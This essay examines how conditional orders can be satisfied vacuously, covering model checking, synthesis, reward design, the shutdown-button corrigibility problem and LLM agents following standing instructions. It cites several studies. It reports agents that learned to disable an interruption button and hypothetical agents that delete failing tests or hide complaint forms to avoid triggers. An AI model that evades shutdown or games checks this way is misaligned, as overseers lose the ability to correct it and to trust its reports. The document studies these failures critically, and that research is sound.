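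Engineers call one possible course of events a run. If nobody calls the lift during a run, the formula is true of that run, even if the lift has no motor. Likewise, on the material reading, an order about what to do if it rains is satisfied in a week without rain. Tests of physical systems have this weakness too. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) discusses a requirement that applies only if the speed exceeds 100 at some time between 0 and 40. Any test in which the speed does not exceed 100 in that period passes automatically.

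A single run without a call is no cause for concern, since perhaps nobody needed the lift that day. But engineers also use model checkers, programs that examine every run a design allows. A model checker may report that the formula holds in all of them only because the designer forgot to connect the call button, so no run contains a call.

Engineers call this a vacuous pass. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem and finding an efficient way to detect it, in work first published in 1997. Kupferman and Vardi soon gave a more general definition, under which a formula passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result.

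The simplest test is to replace one part of the formula with "true" or "false" and run the checker again. If we replace the response with "false", no call can ever be answered as the order requires, so a design passes only if nobody ever calls the lift. If we replace the request with "true", the lift has to keep coming to the third floor whether or not anyone calls it.

| Design | Original formula | Response replaced with "false" | Request replaced with "true" |
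|---|---|---|---|
| Call button disconnected, lift never moves | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Lift comes when called and otherwise stays put | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Lift visits every floor in turn, called or not | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Lift ignores calls and never moves | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the second design satisfies the original formula and violates both altered ones, so it is the only design in which both parts of the order matter. The first design satisfies the original formula because the condition never occurs. The third satisfies it because the lift would come whether or not the condition occurs.

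The third design may have nothing wrong with it, so engineers don't treat every vacuous pass as a fault. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) point out that some detection methods make users wait a long time for results that don't interest them. They therefore concentrate on what they call temporal antecedent failure, which is roughly the case of the disconnected button. In their experience, it always indicated a problem in the design, in the assumptions about its surroundings or in the formula. Their method detects it and finds its cause with a negligible increase in running time.

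An order can also contain an idle part before anyone has built a design to check. For example, another requirement may already rule out the order's condition. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that idle parts were common in published GR(1) specifications, a widely used type.

Checks for vacuity matter more now that language models write many of the formulas. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) warns that hardware requirements written by a language model may pass vacuously. One possible cause is that the model gets a signal's name wrong, so the condition never holds and the requirement passes. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists this cause along with overly strict assumptions about the design's environment, and proposes sending vacuous requirements back to a language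 model for repair. Commercial tools such as Cadence JasperGold already report which passes are vacuous.

According to *Bounded Loops*, software agents have no such protection. An agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and checks its work, usually relies on handwritten tests. If the rule is that every test in a folder must pass, the harness may accept an empty folder, and no standard tool would warn that there were no tests to run.

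### Learning to avoid the trigger

A condition can be idle by mistake, as when a designer forgets to connect a button. It can also be idle because a machine that learns by trial and error has learned to avoid it, since avoiding it works well enough.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, demonstrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a conditional order that if the agent steps on a square labeled "act", it must later visit one labeled "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and then "reset", and the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the order on the material reading, but only the first triggers it.

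To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still have succeeded if visiting "reset" had been impossible. Only the route that avoids "act" passes this test. An agent's vacuity score is the proportion of its successful runs that pass.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each of several kinds of reward. When agents were rewarded only at the end, for satisfying all the requirements, 44 of the 50 had a higher vacuity score than comparable agents, and the average difference was 0.237. When agents also received credit for progress towards satisfying the requirements, the average difference was −0.165, so they tended to trigger the order more often than comparable agents. Bacchiani proves that the same strategies are best under both rewards, so the two groups differed in which of several equally good strategies they happened to learn.

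In a taxi game where agents were ordered to return to a certain location after any maintenance warning, every trained agent avoided getting a warning. Nobody can tell from their perfect record whether they would return after one. Bacchiani advises testing agents in situations that force the trigger to occur, and preferring an agent that has carried out the order over an equally successful one that hasn't.

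That advice is sound for testing, but it isn't a reason to want more maintenance warnings. If the taxi avoids them by driving carefully, its owner should be pleased. The vacuity score shows that the agent avoided the condition but not how, so someone still has to find that out.

Bacchiani shows that weakening an order, training again and comparing the results often fails to reveal whether the order influenced training. An agent that never steps on "act" does perfectly with or without the order about "reset", so a difference between two rounds of training may be due to chance. Comparing two incompatible goals works better. When Bacchiani required one group of agents to visit "act" and forbade another group to do so, all 50 agents in each group learned what their own goal required.

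### Programs that win by making an assumption fail

In reactive synthesis, an engineer specifies what a program should do, and software constructs a program that is guaranteed to meet the specification. "Reactive" means that the program keeps responding to its environment, which may include people, other programs and physical objects. Few programs can work properly in every environment, so the specification is usually conditional. It requires certain guarantees to hold if the environment behaves as assumed.

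*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a conditional specification to a football coach's promise to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes.

Synthesis software can find the second kind of solution because it treats the task as a game between the program and its environment. The program wins if the guarantees hold or the assumptions fail, and the software looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the program has to grant each request at the next step. It may assume two things about the environment:

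- Requests never stop for good.
- After making a request, the environment makes no further request until it has received a grant.

A program that never grants anything wins this game.

1. The environment makes its first request.
2. The program doesn't grant it, so the guarantee fails.
3. If the environment makes another request, it breaks the second assumption.
4. If it waits for a grant instead, it waits forever. Requests have then stopped for good, which breaks the first assumption.

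Either way an assumption fails, so the program has met its specification without granting a single request.

Existing software does produce programs like this. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. Each robot has to keep visiting two corners, and both have to pass through the same narrow middle. They used slugs, an existing synthesis tool, to generate a program for the first robot, on the assumption that the second keeps reaching its own corners. A sensible program would let the second robot through and then cross. In the generated program, the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper part of the maze, then drives into the lower left corner, which the second robot needs to visit, and stays there forever. The second robot can then no longer do what the specification assumes, so the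 first satisfies the specification without continuing to visit its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test with larger mazes and compared the standard method with one of their own that doesn't allow blocking. The number of states in the table measures how complicated the program is.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard method | Method that doesn't allow blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
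| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every program the standard method produced blocked the other robot. The blocking programs are also far smaller, because parking in a corner takes much less planning than taking turns in a corridor. Someone who preferred programs only for being short would therefore choose the blocking ones.

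### Remedies for blocking

One remedy is to consider which violation comes first. Bloem and colleagues describe a stricter reading of the conditional, which Klein and Pnueli also studied. On that reading, the program loses if it breaks a guarantee while the assumptions about the environment still hold. This rules out the program that never grants requests, because it breaks its guarantee at the second step, before the environment has violated any assumption.

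But the stricter reading works only for guarantees that a program can break at a definite moment. Suppose the specification requires the program to grant each request eventually, instead of at the next step. However long the program has waited, it could still grant the request later, so there is no moment at which it has broken the guarantee. Meanwhile the environment has to either repeat its request or give up, and the earlier trick works again.

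Another approach is to choose assumptions that the program can't make false. Klein and Pnueli called specifications with such assumptions well separated, and Maoz and Ringert later developed ways to find the assumptions responsible when a specification isn't well separated. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) had already proposed a similar condition, that some environment must satisfy the assumption whatever the program does. Bloem and colleagues explain how to check for this by treating the environment as the player and testing whether it has a strategy that makes its assumptions true against every program.

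Majumdar and colleagues made their maze pass this check by letting the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first. Since blocking was now impossible, the standard method produced programs that did the job, and in the smallest maze its program grew from 10 states to 35. However, engineers usually can't give other robots the power to jump. Bloem and colleagues consider the requirement rather strong, because many reasonable assumptions depend on some cooperation from the program. For example, a landlord who promises to repair a flat if the tenant reports any damage could prevent those reports by changing his phone number, but it's reasonable to assume the tenant can report damage as long as he keeps the number.

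When the assumption can't be protected in this way, the remaining option is to forbid the program from blocking it. Majumdar and colleagues require that at every point in every run, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumptions. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) similarly generate programs that never prevent an assumption from being met.

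No one can check this requirement from a single run. The second robot may stay away from a corner because the first is blocking it or because it never tried to go there, and its recorded movements could be the same in both cases. To tell the difference, we need to know what the second robot could have done. As in the nurse's case, the ban on preventing the condition has to be a separate requirement.

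The ban doesn't ensure that the environment has a convenient way to meet its assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the other robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. Their program meets the requirement by leaving the upper right open, but it blocks the way back to the lower left, so the other robot is stuck.

Obliging games demand more of the program. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) explains that the program must achieve its own goal whatever the other side does, while leaving the other side able to cooperate in achieving a second goal. Majumdar and colleagues note that this is harder than their version, in which the program must meet its guarantees only when the assumptions hold.

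A program can meet a conditional specification without doing its task if the condition fails, even when the program didn't cause the failure. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that has to keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot could make the condition false by blocking a door. But the condition is also false if someone leaves one door locked, and the robot then meets its specification even if it cleans nothing, although its owner would want it to clean the other rooms.

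Krishna and colleagues prepare a separate strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, and none of these strategies has the robot block a door. As the robot works, it estimates from experience which doors keep opening and increasingly uses the strategy for those. Combining earlier remedies in the obvious way takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees. The new method takes exponentially less time, and in tests it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. It assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot blocks none. That is reasonable for doors in a flat, but not for an opponent who reacts to the robot.

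The vacuum cleaner's owner cares about more than whether a conditional is true. Bloem and colleagues represent this by giving each outcome a value, though only the ranking of the values matters.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Value in standard synthesis | Value if the program should cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | Holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Holds | Fails | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Fails | 1 | 0 |

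The third column is the material conditional's truth table. In the last column, the worst outcome is that both the assumption and the guarantee fail, which is worse than a plain violation, as it was for the doctor who ordered the new dressing.

### Paying a machine to follow a conditional order

An engineer can give a machine a score to maximise instead of checking it or generating its program. Suppose a shop's customer service program has the standing order "if a customer complains, write a report". Five customers complain each week. The program loses 2 points for the effort of writing each report and 10 points for every complaint without a report. It can also discourage all complaints, for example by making the complaint form hard to find, and lose 3 points a week for doing so.

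The program loses 5 × 2 = 10 points if it writes all five reports, 5 × 10 = 50 if it ignores the complaints, and 3 if it discourages them. If it chooses only by score, it will discourage them.

A harsher penalty for missing reports would not stop the machine from discouraging complaints. If it lost 1,000 points for each missing report, it would do far worse by ignoring complaints, but it would still lose 10 points by writing the reports and only 3 by discouraging complaints. The penalty applies only when the condition holds, so raising it can make compliance better than violation, but it doesn't make either better than preventing the condition.

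The engineer might therefore offer a reward for each report. The table shows the program's weekly score with no reward, a reward of 4 and a reward of 2. The last row leaves out any points the program loses by provoking the extra complaints.

| What the program does | No reward | Reward of 4 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all five reports | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Ignores all five complaints | −50 | −50 | −50 |
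| Discourages all complaints | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Provokes five more complaints and writes ten reports | −20 | +20 | 0 |

With a reward of 4, each complaint adds a net 2 points, so annoying customers raises the total score whenever doing so subtracts less than 2 points per complaint.

A reward of exactly 2 removes both incentives. A program that writes a report for each of n complaints and receives a reward of R for each one scores n × (R − 2). As complaints increase, the score falls if R is less than 2, rises if R is more than 2, and stays at 0 if R is exactly 2. With a reward of 2, the program gains nothing by giving up 3 points to discourage complaints or any points to provoke them, and the penalty still gives it an incentive to write the reports.

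The engineer can set the reward a little too low, because discouraging complaints also lowers the program's score. Any reward above 1.4 is enough here, since 5 × (1.4 − 2) = −3, the same score as discouraging all complaints. But this margin disappears if discouraging complaints barely lowers the score, and the engineer has to know how much effort a report takes. If the true figure is 2.7 and not 2, a reward of 2 leaves the program with a weekly loss of 3.5, and it again scores better by hiding the form.

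The effort of handling a complaint also varies. If simple complaints take 1 point of effort and complicated ones take 3, a reward of 2 matches the average effort, but the program gains a point on each simple complaint and loses one on each complicated complaint. This gives it a reason to attract simple complaints and turn away complicated ones. To prevent this, the reward has to match the effort each complaint takes.

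A program that is indifferent to complaints won't protect the complaint form either. If removing the form saved half a point of effort for some unrelated reason, such as a tidier website, the program would remove it. The right reward removes the incentive that the order created, but adds none to keep the condition possible.

The engineer could add a penalty for discouraging complaints. If reports earned no reward, the penalty would have to be more than 7 points, the difference between 10 and 3. But a penalty for any drop in complaints would also discourage the program from making repairs the shop wants to faulty products. A reward of 2 with no such penalty would make the program indifferent both to repairing products and to hiding forms. The shop has to value satisfied customers separately to get the repairs.

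Scores based on counts have the same weakness. Minimising violations rewards a program for preventing the condition, and maximising satisfactions rewards it for bringing the condition about. The proportion of complaints that led to a report avoids both faults, but it is undefined when there are no complaints, because it is then zero divided by zero. Entering 100% for that case restores the material reading and the reward for hiding the form.

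### The shutdown button

The best-known conditional order in the theory of artificial intelligence is "if someone presses the button, shut down". In a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues asked what goal would make a machine follow it. A machine is corrigible, in their sense, if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including being switched off. They listed five things that the goal should achieve, which *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarise:

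- The machine has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
- Any new machine that it builds is corrigible too.
- In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third items repeat the complaint problem. Suppose the machine expects its normal work to be worth 100, and that once someone has pressed the button, it can gain only by shutting down. The machine has a reason to prevent a press if shutting down is worth 0, and a reason to cause one if shutting down is worth 120. If shutting down is also worth 100, it has neither reason.

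Stuart Armstrong proposed this balance in 2010 under the name utility indifference. When the machine shuts down, it receives a compensatory reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected. This corresponds to awarding exactly 2 points per report and has similar faults.

The first fault concerns when the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the reward for shutting down equals the value the machine expects from continuing once it has reached the point where someone may press the button. Suppose continuing from that point is worth 90, while a different plan that never reaches it is worth 100. The compensation is 90, so a press makes no difference to the machine once it is there, but it still has a reason to choose the other plan. The 2017 paper suggests basing the compensation on what the machine would expect if it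 avoided shutdown, which is 100 here. Shutting down and the other plan would then be worth the same. But if the machine reached the point where someone may press the button, it would prefer a press, worth 100, to continuing, worth 90.

Indifference also gives the machine no reason to maintain the button, just as the customer service program had no reason to keep the complaint form. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an indifferent machine needn't preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure it receives the right instructions, or avoid building new machines that aren't corrigible. Even a small advantage in neglecting any of these precautions would be enough for the machine to neglect it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the balance that indifference requires nearly impossible to achieve and says corrigibility research has reached something of an impasse.

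*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related approach in which machines are built to act as if a shutdown will never happen. Some common learning methods do this without special design, because they evaluate each action assuming the machine will act in the best possible way afterward. Such a machine has no reason to prevent a shutdown or to prepare for one. *Human Control* discusses causal indifference, an improved form of indifference that gives the machine a reason to prepare for a shutdown and to avoid building new machines that aren't corrigible.

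Another approach is to have the machine treat a press of the off switch as evidence about what the person wants. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the machine tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, who knows which. If the machine goes ahead without letting the person intervene, the expected value is 0. If it lets the person switch it off, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The machine therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, which no amount of compensation gave it.

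This is the most attractive solution in theory, because the machine values the button for the same reason that people do. But it depends on the machine being uncertain, because a machine that is sure the plan is good expects to gain nothing by letting the person decide. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the machine must also already be trying to serve the person's goals, which is itself an unsolved problem. A machine that learns its goals from people also has a reason to influence what they teach it, a risk that *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* discusses.

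*Absolutist AI* replaces indifference with duties. The machine it describes would prefer that nobody pressed the button, but it has a duty not to interfere with a press and another to comply with one. These duties hold whatever the machine prefers, so its preferences for and against a press don't need to balance. However, the machine will be motivated to find loopholes, so its designers have to specify the duties exactly and make sure that training instils them.

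*Human Control* reported in 2023 that no algorithm designed to meet the five requirements met them all, although learning a person's goals, as in the off-switch game, did so in some toy problems. *Corrigibility Transformation* has since presented a construction that can start from any goal and satisfies four of the requirements, with an extension for the one about new machines. *Human Control* also adds two requirements: the machine should keep people well enough informed to request a shutdown when that would be beneficial, and shutting down shouldn't itself cause harm. The first addition matters because a machine could be indifferent to the button while the person beside it knew of no reason to press it.

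Even after a good goal has been described mathematically, someone has to train a machine to have it. Bacchiani's experiments test this on a small scale, in a grid world where an agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal and can press a button that disables the interruption. When the reward depended only on the task, 47 of 50 agents learned to press the button. When the reward depended on reaching the goal under an unconditional ban on pressing the button, none of them learned to press it, but they reached the goal only half the time.

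## How language-model agents handle triggered and standing instructions

Giving Bacchiani's agents a conditional order means building it into their rewards. An agent based on a language model such as GPT or Claude can read instructions and operate software, so its user can give the order in plain words, such as "if a test fails, stop and report it". The model then has to apply the order at the right moment, perhaps hours later and in the middle of other work.

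### Where agents get their instructions

Companies that build a product on a language model usually write a system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's first message. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from 50 agents, including Cursor, which writes code, and Manus, which carries out general tasks. They added user requests to make 707 sets of instructions, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. Many requirements are conditional, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". They put the share in real applications at about 42.6%.

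Some products let users save standing instructions of their own, such as always flying economy, and pass these to the model in later conversations. Moghe and colleagues built an early dataset for this situation in *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023). They took existing dialogues between people and assistants, kept the first one or three turns, and turned the rest into standing instructions. If a traveller had asked for American Airlines and an economy seat later in the dialogue, those choices became saved preferences. The model had to combine them with the opening request to produce the right command for the booking software. Each user also had preferences irrelevant to the request, so the model had to work out which ones applied.

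Programmers often keep standing instructions in a file in the project folder, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads when it works there. A project may have both files, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tests whether agents comply less with one when the other contradicts it.

Other instructions take effect only at a particular moment. A scheduled task starts the agent at a set time, such as every Monday at nine. A hook is a command that runs automatically when a certain event happens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach hooks to specific points in the agent's work, such as just after it edits a file.

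An instruction that a user types during a conversation can also be a standing order, but how long it lasts is less clear. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

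When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. A user who wrote "whenever I mention a price, convert it to euros" three weeks ago may think the order is still in force after it has been cut from the text the model receives.

### Triggers that code detects and triggers that the model must notice

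Anthropic says the main advantage of hooks is "deterministic control". Ordinary code detects the event and runs the command, so the model doesn't have to initiate the action. For example, Anthropic suggests using a hook to run a formatting program after every file edit. If the same rule were a line in CLAUDE.md, the program would run only when the model called it.

Many conditions, such as whether a change affects how customers pay, are too vague for ordinary code to evaluate. For these, Anthropic also offers hooks in which code detects the event and a Claude model then assesses whether the condition holds. This makes three arrangements, each with its own typical failures.

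| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code detects the trigger and acts | After every edit, run the formatting program | The code follows a badly written rule exactly |
| Code detects an event, and a model judges the condition | After every edit, a model decides whether the change affects payments | The model misjudges the change |
| The model notices the trigger, judges it and acts | A project file contains "if a change affects payments, add a test" | The model forgets the rule, overlooks the change, misjudges it or doesn't add the test |

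Code can miss triggers too. A hook written for one way of editing files may not run when the agent changes a file in some other way. The person writing the hook also has to choose between events and states, just as the owners of home devices do. But these mistakes are repeatable, so a programmer who finds one can fix it once, whereas a model may follow a rule in one conversation and miss it in another that differs only slightly.

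The middle arrangement prevents the model from omitting the check. That would have helped with the order for Lovenox, where nobody asked the radiologists. This arrangement is probably best for a condition that needs judgment but always arises from a recognisable event. It won't work for "if the customer seems upset, offer to call her" unless someone is willing to pay for a check after every message.

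### Remembering to act

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. It differs from the ability to recall the intention when asked. Someone who knows she meant to buy milk may still walk past the shop. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) borrows four stages from psychological research: forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it, and carrying it out. Its proposed framework for language models separates maintaining an intention from recognising when to act on it.

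Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, tested models on 1,265 tasks of this kind. Early in a conversation the user mentions a fact, for example that there is a cello in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation moves on, and later the user writes something like "I've arrived." The model should then remind the user about the cello without being asked. Other tasks involve deadlines, the user's own if-then rules, interrupted work, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily switched off.

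The tasks come in three versions. In the first, the user needs a reminder. In the second, the user needs the same reminder, but the final message also contains an unrelated request. In the third, the danger has passed before the final message, for instance because the programmer has switched the security check back on, so the model should say nothing about it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models handled correctly.

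| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 93% | 64% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning almost never missed a trigger, but it gave a needless reminder in more than half of the cases where none was needed. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest that some models may have learned to remind people all the time. That fits the difference between the two models but not the effect of more reasoning, which led GPT-5.2 to miss far fewer triggers without giving more false alarms. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages matter less than the finding that the two kinds of error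 can vary separately.

The overall score doesn't show this because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder and only 289 call for silence. A program that always gave the right reminder, whether or not it was needed, would score 77% (976/1,265), better than every model in the table except GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. If we weight the two kinds of task equally, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scores 71% and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scores 69%.

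Most of these tasks contain no order, because the user never asks for a reminder. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget", which turns the task into a conditional order. With the request, GPT-4.1's score on tasks like the one about the cello rose from 57% to 100% when a reminder was needed. When none was needed, its score fell from 82% to 73% because it gave more unneeded reminders.

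In longer conversations, models had more trouble noticing the trigger than retaining the information. When asked directly about the earlier fact, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of further conversation. When it wasn't asked, its rate of timely reminders fell from over 90% to under 40% as the conversation grew. It did much better with the user's own rules, probably because the message that triggers a rule tends to repeat words from the rule. In three of the other four groups of tasks, over 94% of triggers shared no content words with the fact they depended on.

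Some products store old messages and search for relevant ones when a new message arrives. With GPT-4.1, this lowered the overall score from 60% to 52%, again because related messages may not share words. A search for "I've arrived" is unlikely to find a message about a cello. A system that kept important facts permanently in the model's view scored 62%, but it also caused more false alarms, with the rate of correct silence falling from 77% to 55%. Keeping a standing order in view is therefore sensible, but it doesn't help the model recognize when not to act on it.

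Agents often receive a standing order and then work on a long, difficult task. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues placed a competition mathematics problem between the fact and the trigger. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time when it had solved the problem in around 3,000 tokens, and about 40% when it had needed around 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 47% of the time after a correct solution and 38% after a wrong one. The researchers think that hard problems use up capacity the model needs for noticing triggers. Alternatively, a failed attempt may leave the model more confusing text to read.

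### Conditions in long instructions

Qi and colleagues studied requirements that are closer to ordinary conditional orders, since somebody wrote each one down. The 15 models they tested succeeded on 46% to 60% of plainly stated requirements and 24% to 42% of conditional ones. GPT-4o scored 58% and 35%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, but the gap is still informative because it appeared in every model tested.

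Conditional requirements may happen to ask for harder things than unconditional ones. To check this, Qi and colleagues took the conditional requirements that four models had failed, removed the conditions, and tested the models again. In more than 30% of these cases, the model now did what was asked, so its mistake had been about the condition. In the rest, the model still failed, so recognising the trigger wasn't its only problem.

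Qi and colleagues score a conditional requirement only when its condition holds. This matches the third-value reading. It also means a model is not penalized for following the requirement when it doesn't apply. Their results therefore show missed triggers and badly performed actions, but not false triggers.

Sometimes the condition depends on what the model writes. Some requirements apply only if the answer uses certain formatting, and the requirement about the keyword applies only if the answer exceeds 100 words. A model can avoid the keyword requirement by writing 95 words, and the test would leave it out, just as it would if the question were too simple to need a longer answer. This hardly matters for a keyword, but the same scoring would not detect an agent that avoids a safety rule by arranging its work so that the rule never applies.

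*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examines whether models remember formatting rules, such as writing in capital letters, while doing another task. Zhang and colleagues list it among the tests that don't measure false alarms.

*Learning When Skills Work* (2026) takes the opposite approach to false triggers. It concerns agents that learn useful behaviours from past attempts, and the conditions under which each behaviour helps. In one simulated genetics experiment, an agent failed when it watered its plants with a jug, and succeeded when it turned on the sink and moved the flower pots into it. An agent gets the same credit for using a behaviour when its condition holds as for withholding it when the condition doesn't hold.

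A test can also credit an agent for following a rule that made no difference to its behavior. A coding agent that always writes comments will follow "if a function is long, add a comment" even if nobody gives it that rule. *Harness-IF* (2026) addresses this by checking, where possible, what an agent does without the rule, and then scoring only rules that go against its habits. This filter removes rules whose action the agent would take anyway, but a rule that goes against the agent's habits may still have a condition that never occurs. The study also delivers rules to coding agents through several channels, to test whether the agent follows a rule wherever it appears.

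### How untriggered cases distort a compliance rate

Suppose a shop gives its customer service agent the standing order "if a refund is over $100, ask a manager first". The agent handles 1,000 refunds, of which 40 are over $100. The table compares four agents under three ways of scoring.

| Agent | Large refunds it asks about | Small refunds it asks about | Score on the material reading | Score if needless questions count as errors | Score on large refunds only |
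|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 of 40 | 0 of 960 | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Seldom asks | 10 of 40 | 0 of 960 | 97% | 97% | 25% |
| Often asks | 38 of 40 | 60 of 960 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 95% |
| Always asks | 40 of 40 | 960 of 960 | 100% | 4% | 100% |

Under the material reading, the agent that never asks scores 96%, much as the tenant who never closed her window scored high. If needless questions count as errors, as in *Learning When Skills Work*, that agent still scores 96%, and now beats the agent that caught 38 of the 40 large refunds, which scores 93.8%. Scoring only the triggered cases, as Qi and colleagues do, sensibly ranks the agent that caught 38 above the one that never asks, but gives full marks to the agent that interrupts the manager a thousand times.

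The shop should look at both how often the agent missed a large refund and how often it asked about a small one. For the agent that often asks, these rates are 5% and about 6%. It may also help to count the needless questions. That agent asked 98 questions, and 60 of them (61%) were about small refunds. Because small refunds are so much more common than large ones, needless questions can outnumber correct ones even when the agent rarely makes a mistake. A manager who gets that many needless questions may stop reading them.

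Asking about a small refund doesn't violate the order, which was worded with "if" rather than "only if", but nobody requested it either. An unrequested action by a software agent often matters more than closing a window on a dry day, since the agent may send an email, make a payment or delete a file. OpenAI covers such cases with a separate standard, under which an agent must stay within an agreed scope and should not take actions its instructions don't call for. Someone who wants the agent to ask only about large refunds would still do better to write "only".

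### When the agent could prevent the condition

None of these evaluations covers an agent that deliberately makes the condition false. Suppose a user tells an agent, "If a test fails, stop and report it," and the agent deletes a test that would have failed. The remaining tests pass, and the agent carries on without violating the order as worded.

In the 2025 edition of its guidelines for models, OpenAI wanted them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. A user wants to hear about failing tests because they reveal faults in the program, and deleting a failing test leaves the fault in place. OpenAI also wanted agents to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and gave deleting a user's files as an example of a side effect.

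OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to use judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two editions and finds a new note that models should not get around restrictions or prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. An order to stop when a test fails restricts what the agent may do next, and deleting the test gets around that restriction indirectly, so the note seems to apply.

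It applies less clearly to an order such as "if a customer complains, write a report", which requires an action but forbids none. If the agent hides the complaint form, the objection has to be that doing so defeats the order's purpose. Mowshowitz notes with regret that the revision also lets a user override the guidance on side effects, which nobody could override before.

In these provisions, neither edition generally bans an agent from preventing a condition from being met. Such a ban would also stop an agent from repairing the program before running the tests. A harder case, between repairing the program and deleting the test, is a test that may be out of date and would fail even though the program is correct. The new edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", so an agent that thinks the test is out of date should propose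 deleting it and let the user decide.

OpenAI's position is more explicit on orders to shut down. The 2025 edition already ruled out evading shutdown as a goal, and Mowshowitz reports that the new one asks models to actively support shutdown attempts, which goes further than indifference to being shut down.

Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, relies less on rules of this sort. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Under an approach based on character, deleting the test would presumably be wrong for the same reason it would be wrong for a colleague to do it, which is that it conceals a fault from someone who asked to be told. This reason applies whether the order restricts the agent or only requires a report, but the approach depends on the model having the character its makers intended.

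All of these documents describe how agents are meant to behave. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its guidelines, so a user can't treat a published rule against indirect evasion as evidence that agents obey it.

### A record for each occasion

Someone who gives an agent a standing order needs a verdict for each occasion, as a landlord does, but also needs to distinguish a deleted test from one that passed. The two look the same if the only statuses are satisfied, violated and avoided. The record proposed here separates them. It applies distinctions that philosophers and engineers have drawn about conditional orders, but none of the studies or guidelines above proposes it.

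| What happened when the tests were due | Status |
|---|---|
| Every test passed, and the agent had left the tests alone | Not triggered |
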